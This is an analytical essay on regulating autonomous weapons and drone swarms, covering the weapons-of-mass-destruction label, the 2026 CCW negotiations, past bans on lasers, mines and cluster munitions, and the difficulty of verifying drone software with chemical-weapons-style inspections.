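US law defines "weapon of mass destruction" broadly enough to include small conventional weapons. Section 2332a of the federal criminal code covers any "destructive device", such as a bomb, a grenade, a mine, or a missile with more than a quarter of an ounce (seven grams) of explosive. This definition allowed prosecutors to apply the term to the pressure-cooker bombs used in the Boston Marathon attack. A drone carrying one grenade already qualifies, even if a person steers it.

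Labelling swarms as weapons of mass destruction would therefore add almost nothing to this statute. At most, Congress could amend it to include drones that fire ordinary bullets, which it now leaves out because a rifle is not a destructive device. The statute makes it a crime to use such a weapon "without lawful authority", so it does not limit what the US armed forces may buy or use. A separate American statute, on preparing for attacks with weapons of mass destruction, covers only weapons that harm people through toxic chemicals, disease or radiation, so even a very large swarm with explosives would not count.

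### Viveros's legal case

Viveros Álvarez, who has served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, accepts that the UN definition doesn't make clear what separates weapons of mass destruction from other weapons. She looks for the answer in the opinions of two judges at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. In 1996 Mohamed Shahabuddeen stressed that nuclear weapons can "kill millions" in a single use and that their use cannot comply with the law of war. In 2016 Antônio Cançado Trindade stressed that weapons of mass destruction cause unnecessary suffering and that their effects spread beyond military targets. She argues that a swarm of thousands of autonomous weapons would also be indiscriminate, because no operator could follow what it was doing. In her view, a swarm becomes a weapon of mass destruction once it can destroy as much as the older kinds, whatever munitions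 it carries.

Both judges dissented, so their opinions are not the court's view of the law. In 1996 the court declined to say that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every case, and left open whether it could be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence. Shahabuddeen's test is also too strict for her purpose, because no one has shown that a swarm could kill millions in a single use. Most chemical weapons would fail the test as well.

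A deeper problem is that her argument makes the label unnecessary. The existing law of war already forbids using a large swarm that nobody can direct at military targets alone. If a swarm can be directed that way, perhaps at sea, it is not inherently indiscriminate, and her main reason for the label no longer applies. Her remaining reason is destructive power, but she concedes that there is no agreed threshold for it and that a small swarm would not count as a weapon of mass destruction.

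She also claims that using such a weapon would be an international crime by definition, since weapons of mass destruction cause widespread harm. This doesn't follow, because a crime against humanity requires an attack directed against civilians, as she explains. Sinking an enemy fleet with a swarm would not meet that definition, even though massacring villagers with rifles could. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, does not make the use of weapons of mass destruction a crime as such. Its clause on inherently indiscriminate weapons applies only to those listed in an annex that states have never agreed on.

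Her argument is stronger when she claims only that the label's stigma could deter states from using swarms, even if the label restricted nothing at first, and could build support for a binding ban.

### Whether the term is worth keeping

Many people distrust the phrase "weapon of mass destruction" because of the Iraq war. The United States justified its 2003 invasion by accusing Iraq of hiding chemical and biological weapons, and critics argue that the label made these seem as dangerous as nuclear bombs. The complaint is older than the war. In *weapon of mass destruction / WMD /conventional weapon*, an entry on the word-history site Wordorigins, someone who worked on arms control in the Pentagon in the early 1990s recalls that staff there tried to discourage the term because nuclear weapons were "orders of magnitude more destructive" than the others.

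Kallenborn replied in July 2020 that the alternative terms are worse. "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons" is clearer, but it groups an acid attack by one person with a bomb that destroys a city, and it gives no guidance on when to add a new weapon. He thinks "weapons of mass destruction" is the only category that lets governments ask whether a new technology should be treated like the old ones.

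Kallenborn also doubts that the phrase "weapon of mass destruction" misled the public. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll, 17 per cent of Americans favoured military intervention in Syria. Support rose to 63 per cent if Syria used chemical weapons against its own people, and to 70 per cent if it lost control of its stockpile. He concludes that chemical weapons change people's minds about war even without the phrase. But the poll did not test the phrase, and Americans had by then heard chemical and nuclear weapons grouped together for decades, so the grouping could equally explain their reaction.

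Kallenborn's category would be more useful if governments could use it to decide whether a particular swarm qualifies. His working baseline is 1,000 drones, each carrying as much explosive as an M67 hand grenade, and he says governments would need more modelling to set a less arbitrary figure. An M67 holds about 180 grams of explosive, so the swarm would carry about 180 kilograms, less than half as much as a standard American 2,000-pound bomb. The swarm could do more harm with that explosive, because each drone could attack a different person. But a government that called the swarm a weapon of mass destruction would still have to explain why two of those bombs are conventional weapons.

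A numerical limit would also be easy to avoid. Kallenborn admits that an enemy might build a swarm of 999 drones, but argues that a limit would at least reduce the risk of facing 10,000. An army could still keep ten swarms of 999 and link them with a software update on the day of the attack.

### Stigma, priority and nuclear threats

Kallenborn considers the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons among the most successful arms control measures in history. All five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the three main treaties on these weapons, whereas 32 states, including China, Russia and the United States, had stayed out of the landmine treaty when he wrote. He would like the stigma attached to these weapons to extend to swarms. But the label may not explain the treaties' success. States outlawed gas warfare in 1925, before the UN had defined weapons of mass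 destruction, and the five permanent members could join the nuclear treaty because it let them keep their nuclear weapons. If armies find swarms useful, their resistance to the label may outweigh the stigma it creates.

The label could change a government's priorities before it changed any treaty. Many states have intelligence units and export-control offices that work only on weapons of mass destruction, and a government could add drone swarms to their work without other states' agreement. That might help it notice a large order of drone parts from a suspicious buyer. It would also take staff away from work on nerve agents and uranium, which are rarer and easier to recognise than drone parts.

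Some nuclear powers use the same phrase in their threats of retaliation. In 2002 the United States reserved the right to respond with "overwhelming force", including all its options, if it was attacked with weapons of mass destruction. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to the use of nuclear weapons "or other types of weapons of mass destruction". If these governments applied the label to drone swarms, they would be hinting at nuclear retaliation for a swarm attack. That might deter such an attack, but it would also give leaders a ready-made justification for using nuclear weapons.

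A state can make such a threat without the label. The same Russian doctrine separately lists a massive launch of aircraft, missiles and drones across the border. Britain said in 2021 that it might reconsider its promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states if "emerging technologies" came to have an impact comparable to that of chemical or biological weapons. India's doctrine of 2003 names only biological and chemical attacks, so a new label for swarms would not change it.

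An accusation could be dangerous even without a nuclear threat. The Syrian poll suggests that the public will support a war over these weapons even if it would otherwise oppose going to war. Inspectors in Iraq could look for chemicals and factories, but an accusation that a rival was hiding autonomous swarms would concern software, and the rival could hardly disprove it by showing its drones.

The label might also weaken the taboo on the weapons it already covers. If armies routinely used swarms and everyone called them weapons of mass destruction, a commander who used nerve gas could claim to be retaliating in kind. There is little evidence on how likely this is. American prosecutors have stretched the term to cover small bombs without any visible effect on the taboo against gas, but criminal cases are weak evidence of how armies would behave in war.

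### A ban without the label

Governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 without calling them weapons of mass destruction. The treaty defines such a mine by how it works, as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", so anti-vehicle mines stayed legal. Governments did not have to show that mines kill as many people as poison gas, or agree on how many mines are too many.

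In his Brookings article, Kallenborn suggests a similar treaty for autonomous weapons that use machine learning to attack people. It would leave out weapons aimed at vehicles or missiles, and he hopes this precision would make it easier for the great powers to agree. The treaty would apply to a single robot with a rifle, which the label would not cover, but not to a huge swarm that attacked only tanks.

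He also suggests sorting autonomous weapons into tiers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules with different restrictions. The tier would depend on how likely a weapon is to make a mistake and how badly a mistake would harm civilians. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would be in the lowest tier, and offensive weapons that use machine learning to attack people would be in a higher one. Autonomous nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons would be in the top tier, and he would forbid all use of them. With tiers, governments would avoid the all-or-nothing choice that comes with the label, but a software update could move a weapon from one tier to another.

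The landmine treaty also shows the limits of this approach. China, Russia and the United States have not joined despite its clear definition, and it binds only its parties. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, had gone without anti-personnel mines for years. In 2025 they decided to leave the treaty because they thought they might have to fight and wanted mines for their defence. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* listed such withdrawals among the worries at that autumn's UN disarmament meetings.

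## The treaty talks on autonomous weapons and the rule of consensus

The governments negotiating in Geneva on autonomous weapons treat them as conventional weapons and describe them by how they work, as the landmine treaty does with mines. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a decision passes only if no party objects. In October 2026, 163 states voted in New York for negotiations on these weapons. A month later in Geneva, a few military powers kept the CCW's parties from promising that any rules would be binding.

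### How a proposal becomes a protocol

The CCW restricts weapons through its protocols, and a government that joins chooses which protocols to accept. A new protocol has to get through four stages.

1. The parties give a group of experts a mandate, either at their annual meeting or at the review conference they hold every five years. One objection can stop the mandate or weaken its wording.
2. The experts, who represent their governments, write a text and adopt it in a report. One objection can remove a clause.
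3. The parties adopt the text as a protocol. One objection can stop it altogether.
4. Governments ratify the protocol. It takes effect six months after the twentieth has done so and binds only those that accept it. Nobody can block the others at this stage.

Article 8 of the convention lets states bypass the first stage. Any party may propose a protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN must convene a conference on it. Panama suggested exploring this in September 2026. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol by consensus, as states did the convention, so an objector could still block it there.

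A state can have reason to block a protocol even if it need not join. States that stay out can still face criticism for breaking the protocol, and courts may eventually treat a widely accepted rule as customary law, which binds states that never signed. The delegate of Türkiye, where the Kargu drone is made, stated for the record on 4 September 2026 that joining consensus on the experts' text did not mean accepting its rules as settled customary law, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

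Some states that want binding rules still prefer to negotiate by consensus. South Africa called for negotiations to begin but warned against moving them out of the CCW. Singapore said that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons stayed outside it. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records both statements, which were made at a preparatory meeting the week after the experts finished.

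### From 2013 to the mandate of 2023

In 2013 the CCW's parties asked for an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts first met in 2014. Since 2017 a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which UN documents call the GGE on LAWS, has done most of the work on the subject. It is open to every party.

By March 2019, according to Swissinfo's *Killer robots*, 28 countries wanted to ban autonomous weapons before anyone had them, while the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea were among a handful that opposed any treaty. The states compromised that year on a list of 11 guiding principles. Under one of them, quoted in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, people must keep responsibility because they cannot transfer it to a machine. The principles are not binding, and none of them rules out a particular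 weapon.

Campaigners hoped that the review conference of December 2021 would order treaty negotiations. A diplomat involved in the talks had already warned that there was not enough support, according to Daily Times' *As Geneva negotiations begin, UN Secretary-General asks for action against "killer robots"*, which named Russia among the likely opponents. The conference again required consensus and gave the experts ten more days of meetings, as GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records.

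In 2023 the parties found wording that both sides could accept. They asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reproduced in United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so opponents of a treaty could help write the text without conceding that it would become law. The group spent 30 days on this work over three years.

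Meanwhile, more governments wanted to start negotiating. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that 42 states made a joint statement in September 2025. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026) reports that by March 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them. Those 66 are just over half of the CCW's 128 parties and would be a majority if it decided by vote.

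### The elements agreed on 4 September 2026

The experts adopted their text by consensus on the last evening of their mandate. American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending it, according to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Comparing the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), with what delegates said about the final version shows what was removed from each clause.

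The opening clause gives the agreed description of an autonomous weapon. In the December draft, a weapon still counted as autonomous even if a person had set the parameters of its targets, or if an army used it only to damage objects or injure people. The United States welcomed the agreed description, saying the group had long been unable to reach one. The description is provisional, and the parties may change it.

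The next clauses confirm two principles that no state disputes: international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and its duties fall on states and people, not on machines.

The prohibitions were harder to agree. The December draft would have forbidden three things:

- using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law
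- using them where their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires
- using them to attack civilians

All three largely restate present law, but the second comes closest to a test a commander could apply before launching a weapon. The ICRC (2026) singled it out for that reason in its comments on the July draft. Brazil said in September that the final text had weakened the prohibitions and no longer recognised the one on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, but France told the same meeting that the text contained clear prohibitions. The most likely explanation is that the final text kept the general bans but dropped the practical test.

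In the December draft, the clause on human control came with a list of measures that states "should" take. They should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it disables itself, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. France later listed limits on such changes among the subjects missing from the final text.

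Other clauses apply before a weapon reaches the battlefield. States are to review whether it is lawful, and the December draft also asked them to test it realistically, train its operators and reduce bias in its data. States could not agree on when an army must repeat the review after modifying a weapon. This is a serious gap, because a software update can change how a weapon selects its targets.

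In September the group also removed a requirement that the weapons be reliable, predictable and traceable, meaning that investigators can reconstruct what happened. The December draft had left it out too, so Brazil was not quite right when it said that every earlier version had contained it. Some delegates complained about the December omission in January, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The July draft restored the requirement, and the ICRC praised the draft for this.

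The last clauses keep states and individuals responsible for what the weapons do. The December draft would also have required states to investigate possible violations of the law. Mexico wanted stronger wording on accountability, and France thought the experts still had to work out how to apply it in practice.

None of this is binding. Türkiye stated that the word "must" in the text reflects only duties each state already has. The main achievement is that Russia, the United States, China and India accepted a common description of the weapon and a common outline of what rules should cover.

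### What happened to "meaningful human control"

The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Supporters wanted a standard that a person could fail to meet, for instance by approving a machine's suggestions without understanding them. By 2019 several states wanted rules to affirm this principle for selecting and attacking targets. Opponents objected that nobody had defined "meaningful", and the United States preferred to speak of human judgement.

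The December draft used a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The September text, as American, Brazilian and Turkish delegates quote it, refers to "control and human judgment". In this order, "human" clearly describes only the judgement, so a government could argue that a machine may supply some of the control. Italy told the preparatory meeting that people may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. Even before the final changes, the experts' last session included a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to the programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

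Suppose a commander sends fifty drones to attack any armoured vehicles they find in an area of four square kilometres. She has checked that no civilians live there, and the drones will switch themselves off after an hour. She has exercised judgement and limited the target, place and time. But if a refugee convoy enters the area after twenty minutes, she can't call the drones back. The December draft's provision on deactivation would still have allowed this, because it accepted self-deactivation as an alternative to a stop command. Someone who thinks control requires the ability to intervene would say she lost it at launch.

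Türkiye said the text does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, and Russia wants each state to decide how it exercises control. If every government may define control for itself, the requirement will prohibit little that any of them wants to do.

RBC-Ukraine reports that the American and Russian amendments removed a requirement for a person to check targets chosen by AI before a strike. That requirement would have ruled out most autonomous weapons, which by definition attack without such a check. The December draft had called only for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of target selection. Either a later draft was stricter, or RBC-Ukraine overstated the December clause.

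### Where the states stand

Press accounts of the November conference disagree about the positions of France, Germany, Britain and China. *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), from the American public radio station WGCU, listed France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying *The Guardian*, listed France, Germany and Britain as opponents of a new binding law and described China as supporting a protocol, or at least open to one. According to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding rules. The states' own statements in September were more cautious.

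| State | Its own statement, September 2026 | Press accounts, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | The next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but France would work towards any mandate that could win consensus | For binding rules (WGCU), against (Antena 3), or for a mixture (HeadTopics) |
| Germany | Wants a "meaningful instrument", without saying whether it should bind | For binding rules (WGCU) or against (Antena 3) |
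| United Kingdom | Wants a new mandate that builds on the elements, without saying whether rules should bind | Against binding rules (Antena 3) |
| China | Wants rules to keep developing under a mandate that all can accept | For a protocol or open to one (Antena 3) |
| United States | Wants several more years of expert work on how existing law applies | For non-binding guidelines within five years (WGCU) |
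| Russia | Sees no convincing case for new restrictions | Led the opposition (Antena 3) |
| Türkiye | The work should not be a step towards binding rules | Against binding rules (Antena 3) |

France was therefore willing to negotiate, and its statement best fits a mixture of binding and non-binding rules. Germany and Britain had left the question open two months before the conference. They may have argued against a treaty in November, when much of the bargaining took place in private. But Antena 3's account is unclear on this point, because it also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one.

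China has been vague for years. Its 2018 position paper described weapons with five features: they are lethal, they carry out their task without human intervention, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban based on this definition would leave China free to build almost anything else. The September description is much broader, and China joined the consensus on it but offered no definition of its own at the preparatory meeting. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde describes China's "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

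The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. On this view, armies need only guidance on how to apply the rules of distinction and proportionality. The United States also claims that automatic targeting can spare civilians. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons lends this some support, recognising that emerging technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

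Supporters of new rules reply that existing law puts duties on people, and that it may be hard to hold anyone responsible when a machine chose the target and nobody intended the result. They also have a good answer to the claim that existing law is enough, which is that a government that accepts that law should lose little by repeating it. Brazil pointed out that some of what the experts cut in September came from existing law. An American lawyer might say that rewording an old rule can change it. That is a fair reason to argue over the wording, but a weak one for keeping the whole text voluntary.

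Russia goes further than the United States. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce the harm that humanitarian law is meant to limit. Russia wants the expert group to remain a place for discussion, and it calls debate in other UN bodies counterproductive. This position benefits Russia because it can block a decision in the CCW but not in the General Assembly. Campaigners suspect that Russia also wants to avoid criticism of its drones in Ukraine.

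The ICRC (2026) plan would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot foresee well enough and those designed or used to target people. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature. A ship's missile defences would remain lawful, but the drones that a Ukrainian unit reportedly released to attack whatever they saw would not. The experts' elements did not include the ban on targeting people even in July, so negotiators would have to add it against the wishes of states that had just removed weaker clauses.

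India and Singapore stand between the two camps. India wants more time and fears that rules could stigmatise a useful technology. Singapore hopes for binding rules but thinks a premature treaty would fail.

### The vote in October and the conference in November

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. The Straits Times reports that 163 states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Britain, France and Germany therefore did not vote against negotiations. The vote did not bind any state, and those that supported "an instrument" had not promised to accept a treaty.

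Before the Geneva conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW launch negotiations. According to Antena 3, they wanted a binding treaty within a year. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign organisations similarly asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The American plan would have taken five years to produce guidelines.

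The conference opened on Monday 16 November and stalled at once because Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. Without agreement on that, the parties could not adopt an agenda, and the Swiss president moved the talks into closed informal meetings. On Thursday Russia demanded changes to passages of the draft report that did not concern autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia was stalling on purpose, but that the American delegates, who mentioned that week's talks between Trump and Xi on human control, wanted a text that everyone could accept.

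The parties agreed at about five o'clock on Saturday morning to give the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but granted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The procedural quarrels left the review conference no time for its intended task of checking how well the convention works.

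The new mandate goes somewhat further than the old one, because the group now has to write an instrument, not just its elements, but the subject is narrower. Anews describes the instrument as covering how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states implement it, alongside "other possible measures". A ban on targeting people would be new law, so an opponent could argue that it falls outside the main task. Before any protocol exists, the group must also agree on its text and legal form, and the parties must then adopt it, and Russia or any other party can block each of these decisions.

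Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favor of a treaty during the conference. Under the consensus rule, these countries can affect the result only by persuading the few that object.

### Lasers, mines and cluster munitions

States have used the CCW to ban a new weapon once, in 1995, when they agreed to a protocol on lasers designed to blind people permanently. American and Chinese companies had developed such lasers, but no army depended on them, and the Pentagon dropped its opposition shortly before the conference. The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept the ones they use to measure distances and guide bombs. The major powers had so little to lose that they did not block the protocol, and many of them later joined.

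*The Guardian*, as cited by Antena 3, says the CCW has adopted no new weapons law in 30 years. The 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war is an exception, but it mainly requires states to clear unexploded munitions after the fighting.

In 1996 the parties to the CCW compromised on landmines, tightening the rules on how armies may use them but rejecting a total ban. That October Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate separately, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty in December 1997. The negotiators could settle disputes by vote, so the United States could not force through the exception it wanted for Korea, and it never joined the treaty. WGCU notes that the United States nevertheless stopped deploying mines over time and reduced its stockpile, which suggests that a treaty can influence a state outside it. That influence has limits, since the United States sent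 anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024.

Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. It launched talks in February 2007 after the CCW failed to agree on negotiations for a ban, and governments adopted a treaty 15 months later. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that treaty, says 15 months would also be enough for one on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons on a large scale in their war.

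| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty adopted | 1995 | 1997 | 2008 |
| Route | Inside the CCW, by consensus | Outside, with voting allowed | Outside, with voting allowed |
| Military use before the ban | Almost none | Very widespread | Widespread |
| United States, Russia and China | All joined | None joined | None joined |

Autonomous weapons were more like blinding lasers in 2013, when nobody was known to have used one against people, than they are now. Brazil's delegate told the conference in November that these are no longer weapons of the future. That may be premature. Burkhalter (2026) reports in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm in August that anyone had used autonomous weapons against people. But armies now spend heavily on them, and governments are less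 willing to give up a weapon once their generals have planned around it.

### What has made bans succeed

The historical study by the Center for a New American Security distinguishes between whether states want to limit a weapon and whether the limit is feasible. Whether they want a limit depends on how useful, horrible or destabilising the weapon seems. A limit is feasible if states can draw a clear line, keep to it in combat and tell whether others do the same, and if only a small number of states need to cooperate.

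Blinding lasers met nearly all of these conditions. Anti-personnel mines met fewer, since armies found them useful, but it was clear what a ban would cover, and photographs of injured children made the harm obvious. Autonomous weapons are also useful to armies, because they resist jamming, and many states can build simple ones. Checking whether a rival complies would be difficult too, since the decisive part of the weapon is software.

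If the aim is a clear rule, the ICRC's plan is better than some of the alternatives. Soldiers can understand "no autonomous attacks on people" much as they understood "no gas", although gunners would still need to know whether they may attack a truck with a driver in it. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" sets no fixed limit, because how much is enough depends on the context. But the military powers would have to give up more under the ICRC's rule, so it is less likely to win consensus. The negotiators in Geneva may therefore reach consensus only on a rule that forbids very little.

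States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group of experts, warned in March 2026 that some countries might do this if the CCW failed. Stop Killer Robots has pointed to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3.

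Such a treaty could include the ban on targeting people. It would at first bind mostly states that do not lead in the technology, so it would not stop Russia or the United States from using autonomous weapons. It could still make it harder for their manufacturers to find buyers and partners abroad, and the weapons might come to carry a stigma like the one attached to mines. The threat of such a treaty also gives its supporters some leverage before 2028. As long as Russia and the United States believe that the other states will stay in Geneva whatever happens, they lose almost nothing by blocking agreement. If more than 90 governments were visibly preparing to negotiate elsewhere, both would have to weigh a mild protocol they had helped to write against a stricter treaty written without them.

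## Chemical weapons inspections as a model for checking armed robots

Governments that agreed on a treaty about autonomous weapons would want to know whether their rivals were obeying it, but the CCW has no inspectors to check. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does have inspectors, and it bans a whole class of weapon while letting industry handle many of the same substances. Inspecting a drone would be harder in one way than inspecting a tank of sarin, because an army could change what the drone does by loading new software after the inspectors leave.

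### How the chemical convention works

Under the convention's "general purpose criterion", every toxic chemical, listed or not, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or policing, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), applies the same test to equipment. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) includes among chemical weapons any devices "intended to be used in violation" of the treaty.

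Waterworks buy chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but chlorine in an artillery shell is a chemical weapon. Inspectors can see that a waterworks has far more chlorine than its customers need, or that somebody has filled shells with it, even though they cannot see what the owner intends.

Three lists, called schedules, help inspectors decide where to look. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) lists toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas, in Schedule 1. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that can go into weapons but have some legitimate uses, and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. One of them, thiodiglycol, is used to make mustard gas but is also a solvent for inks. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in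 the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, but the general ban still covers it.

Governments must declare the relevant chemicals and facilities every year, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). They collect the figures from companies, and must also declare some plants that handle no scheduled chemicals but might be able to make ingredients for weapons. Parties may not trade Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gives those countries a commercial reason to join.

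Inspectors then visit some of the declared sites. The American Chemical Society (ACS) describes these routine inspections as cooperative visits to check the contents of the declaration. By June 2014, inspectors had visited more than 2,000 of the over 5,000 declared industrial sites. They completed their 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015 (OPCW, 2015) and have since carried out about 190 a year.

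If a government suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere on the other's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. No government has ever asked for one, perhaps because the accuser would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and because it may not want to reveal the source of its suspicions.

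The figures below come from the OPCW, except the number of parties, which comes from TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

| Measure | Figure | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 193 | November 2026 |
| Declared chemical weapons destroyed | 72,304 tonnes, or 100 per cent | August 2025 |
| Declared production facilities | 97, of which 74 destroyed and 23 converted to peaceful use | August 2025 |
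| Inspections of chemical weapons and their destruction | 3,518 | August 2025 |
| Industry inspections | 4,891 | August 2025 |
| Challenge inspections | None | October 2025 |

The 100 per cent figure covers only weapons that governments declared. Syria had hidden part of its stockpile, and the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the destruction of another 42 munitions there in August 2026.

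Inspections also cost money. In November 2026 the OPCW was about €20 million short, a quarter of its annual budget, and its director-general asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) attributes the shortfall largely to unpaid American contributions. A large contributor can therefore weaken an inspectorate, even unintentionally, without leaving the treaty.

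### Why the method fits drones badly

Some of the chemical weapons rules would transfer easily to armed robots. Governments could declare how many armed drones of each model they own and which models need an operator's approval to attack. They could also define the banned weapon by intended use, so that the ban covered any drone whose owner meant to use it without a human deciding on each attack.

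The quantity of a chemical and the way its owner stores it give inspectors a clue to what the owner intends. But an army with 100,000 armed drones could plausibly say that it had trained operators to approve every attack, and inspectors couldn't tell from the number of drones whether that was true.

Chemical inspectors at a factory mostly distinguish civilian work from military work, while drone inspectors would have to distinguish one military activity from another, inside bases, on weapons the army expected to use. Even a country that obeyed the treaty would have good reasons for secrecy, since the details that reveal how a drone picks its targets could also help an enemy fool it.

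Kallenborn's risk tiers for autonomous weapons would also be hard to check, because no laboratory could identify a drone's tier by analysing a sample. For chemical weapons, the OPCW sends samples to a network of designated laboratories, which can identify sarin by its molecules wherever it came from.

A challenge inspection might not catch the change either. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can keep inspectors out of the disputed site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, while they watch what leaves. Watching the exits works fairly well against a state that has tonnes of nerve agent to move. But in that time an army with 5,000 drones could reinstall the approved software from a few laptops without taking anything off the site.

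### One drone in two versions

Consider a small attack drone with a camera, a computer, a radio link and two kilograms of explosive. Its software looks for military vehicles. When it finds one, it sends the picture to an operator, and the drone circles until she answers. In simplified form, the decisive instruction is:

```
if target_found and operator_approves: attack
```

A programmer then removes one condition:

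```
if target_found: attack
```

The second drone is an autonomous weapon, yet it has the same weight, camera, antenna and explosive as the first. An inspector who X-rayed both drones, or took them apart, would find no difference in the hardware. Both have a radio link, but that proves only that an operator could approve an attack.

A subtler way to cheat would be to keep the approval step but program the drone to attack if no answer came within ten seconds. At a demonstration for inspectors, with a working radio link, the drone would wait for its operator's answer. In combat, it would attack without approval whenever the enemy jammed the link.

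In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann called it "virtually impossible" for inspectors to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option. They also thought governments would find the attempt far too intrusive. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars that campaigns against autonomous weapons. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014), Gubrud added that even clearly written software can be very hard to interpret, and that an army may obscure or encrypt its code. Even if inspectors understood the code, CNAS points out, the state could update the software on many weapons as soon as they left.

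CNAS mentions two technical remedies that might work in future, monitoring the software continuously for changes or building the restriction into hardware. For this drone, the hardware could be a separate chip that keeps the detonator disconnected until it receives an operator's code. Inspectors could examine the chip and seal it. If the operator had already sent the code, the drone could still finish an attack after losing its radio link, but it could not choose a new target while jammed. Armies want autonomy largely because of jamming. In a desperate war an army might break the seals and replace the chips, though replacing 10,000 chips would take much longer than sending out a software update.

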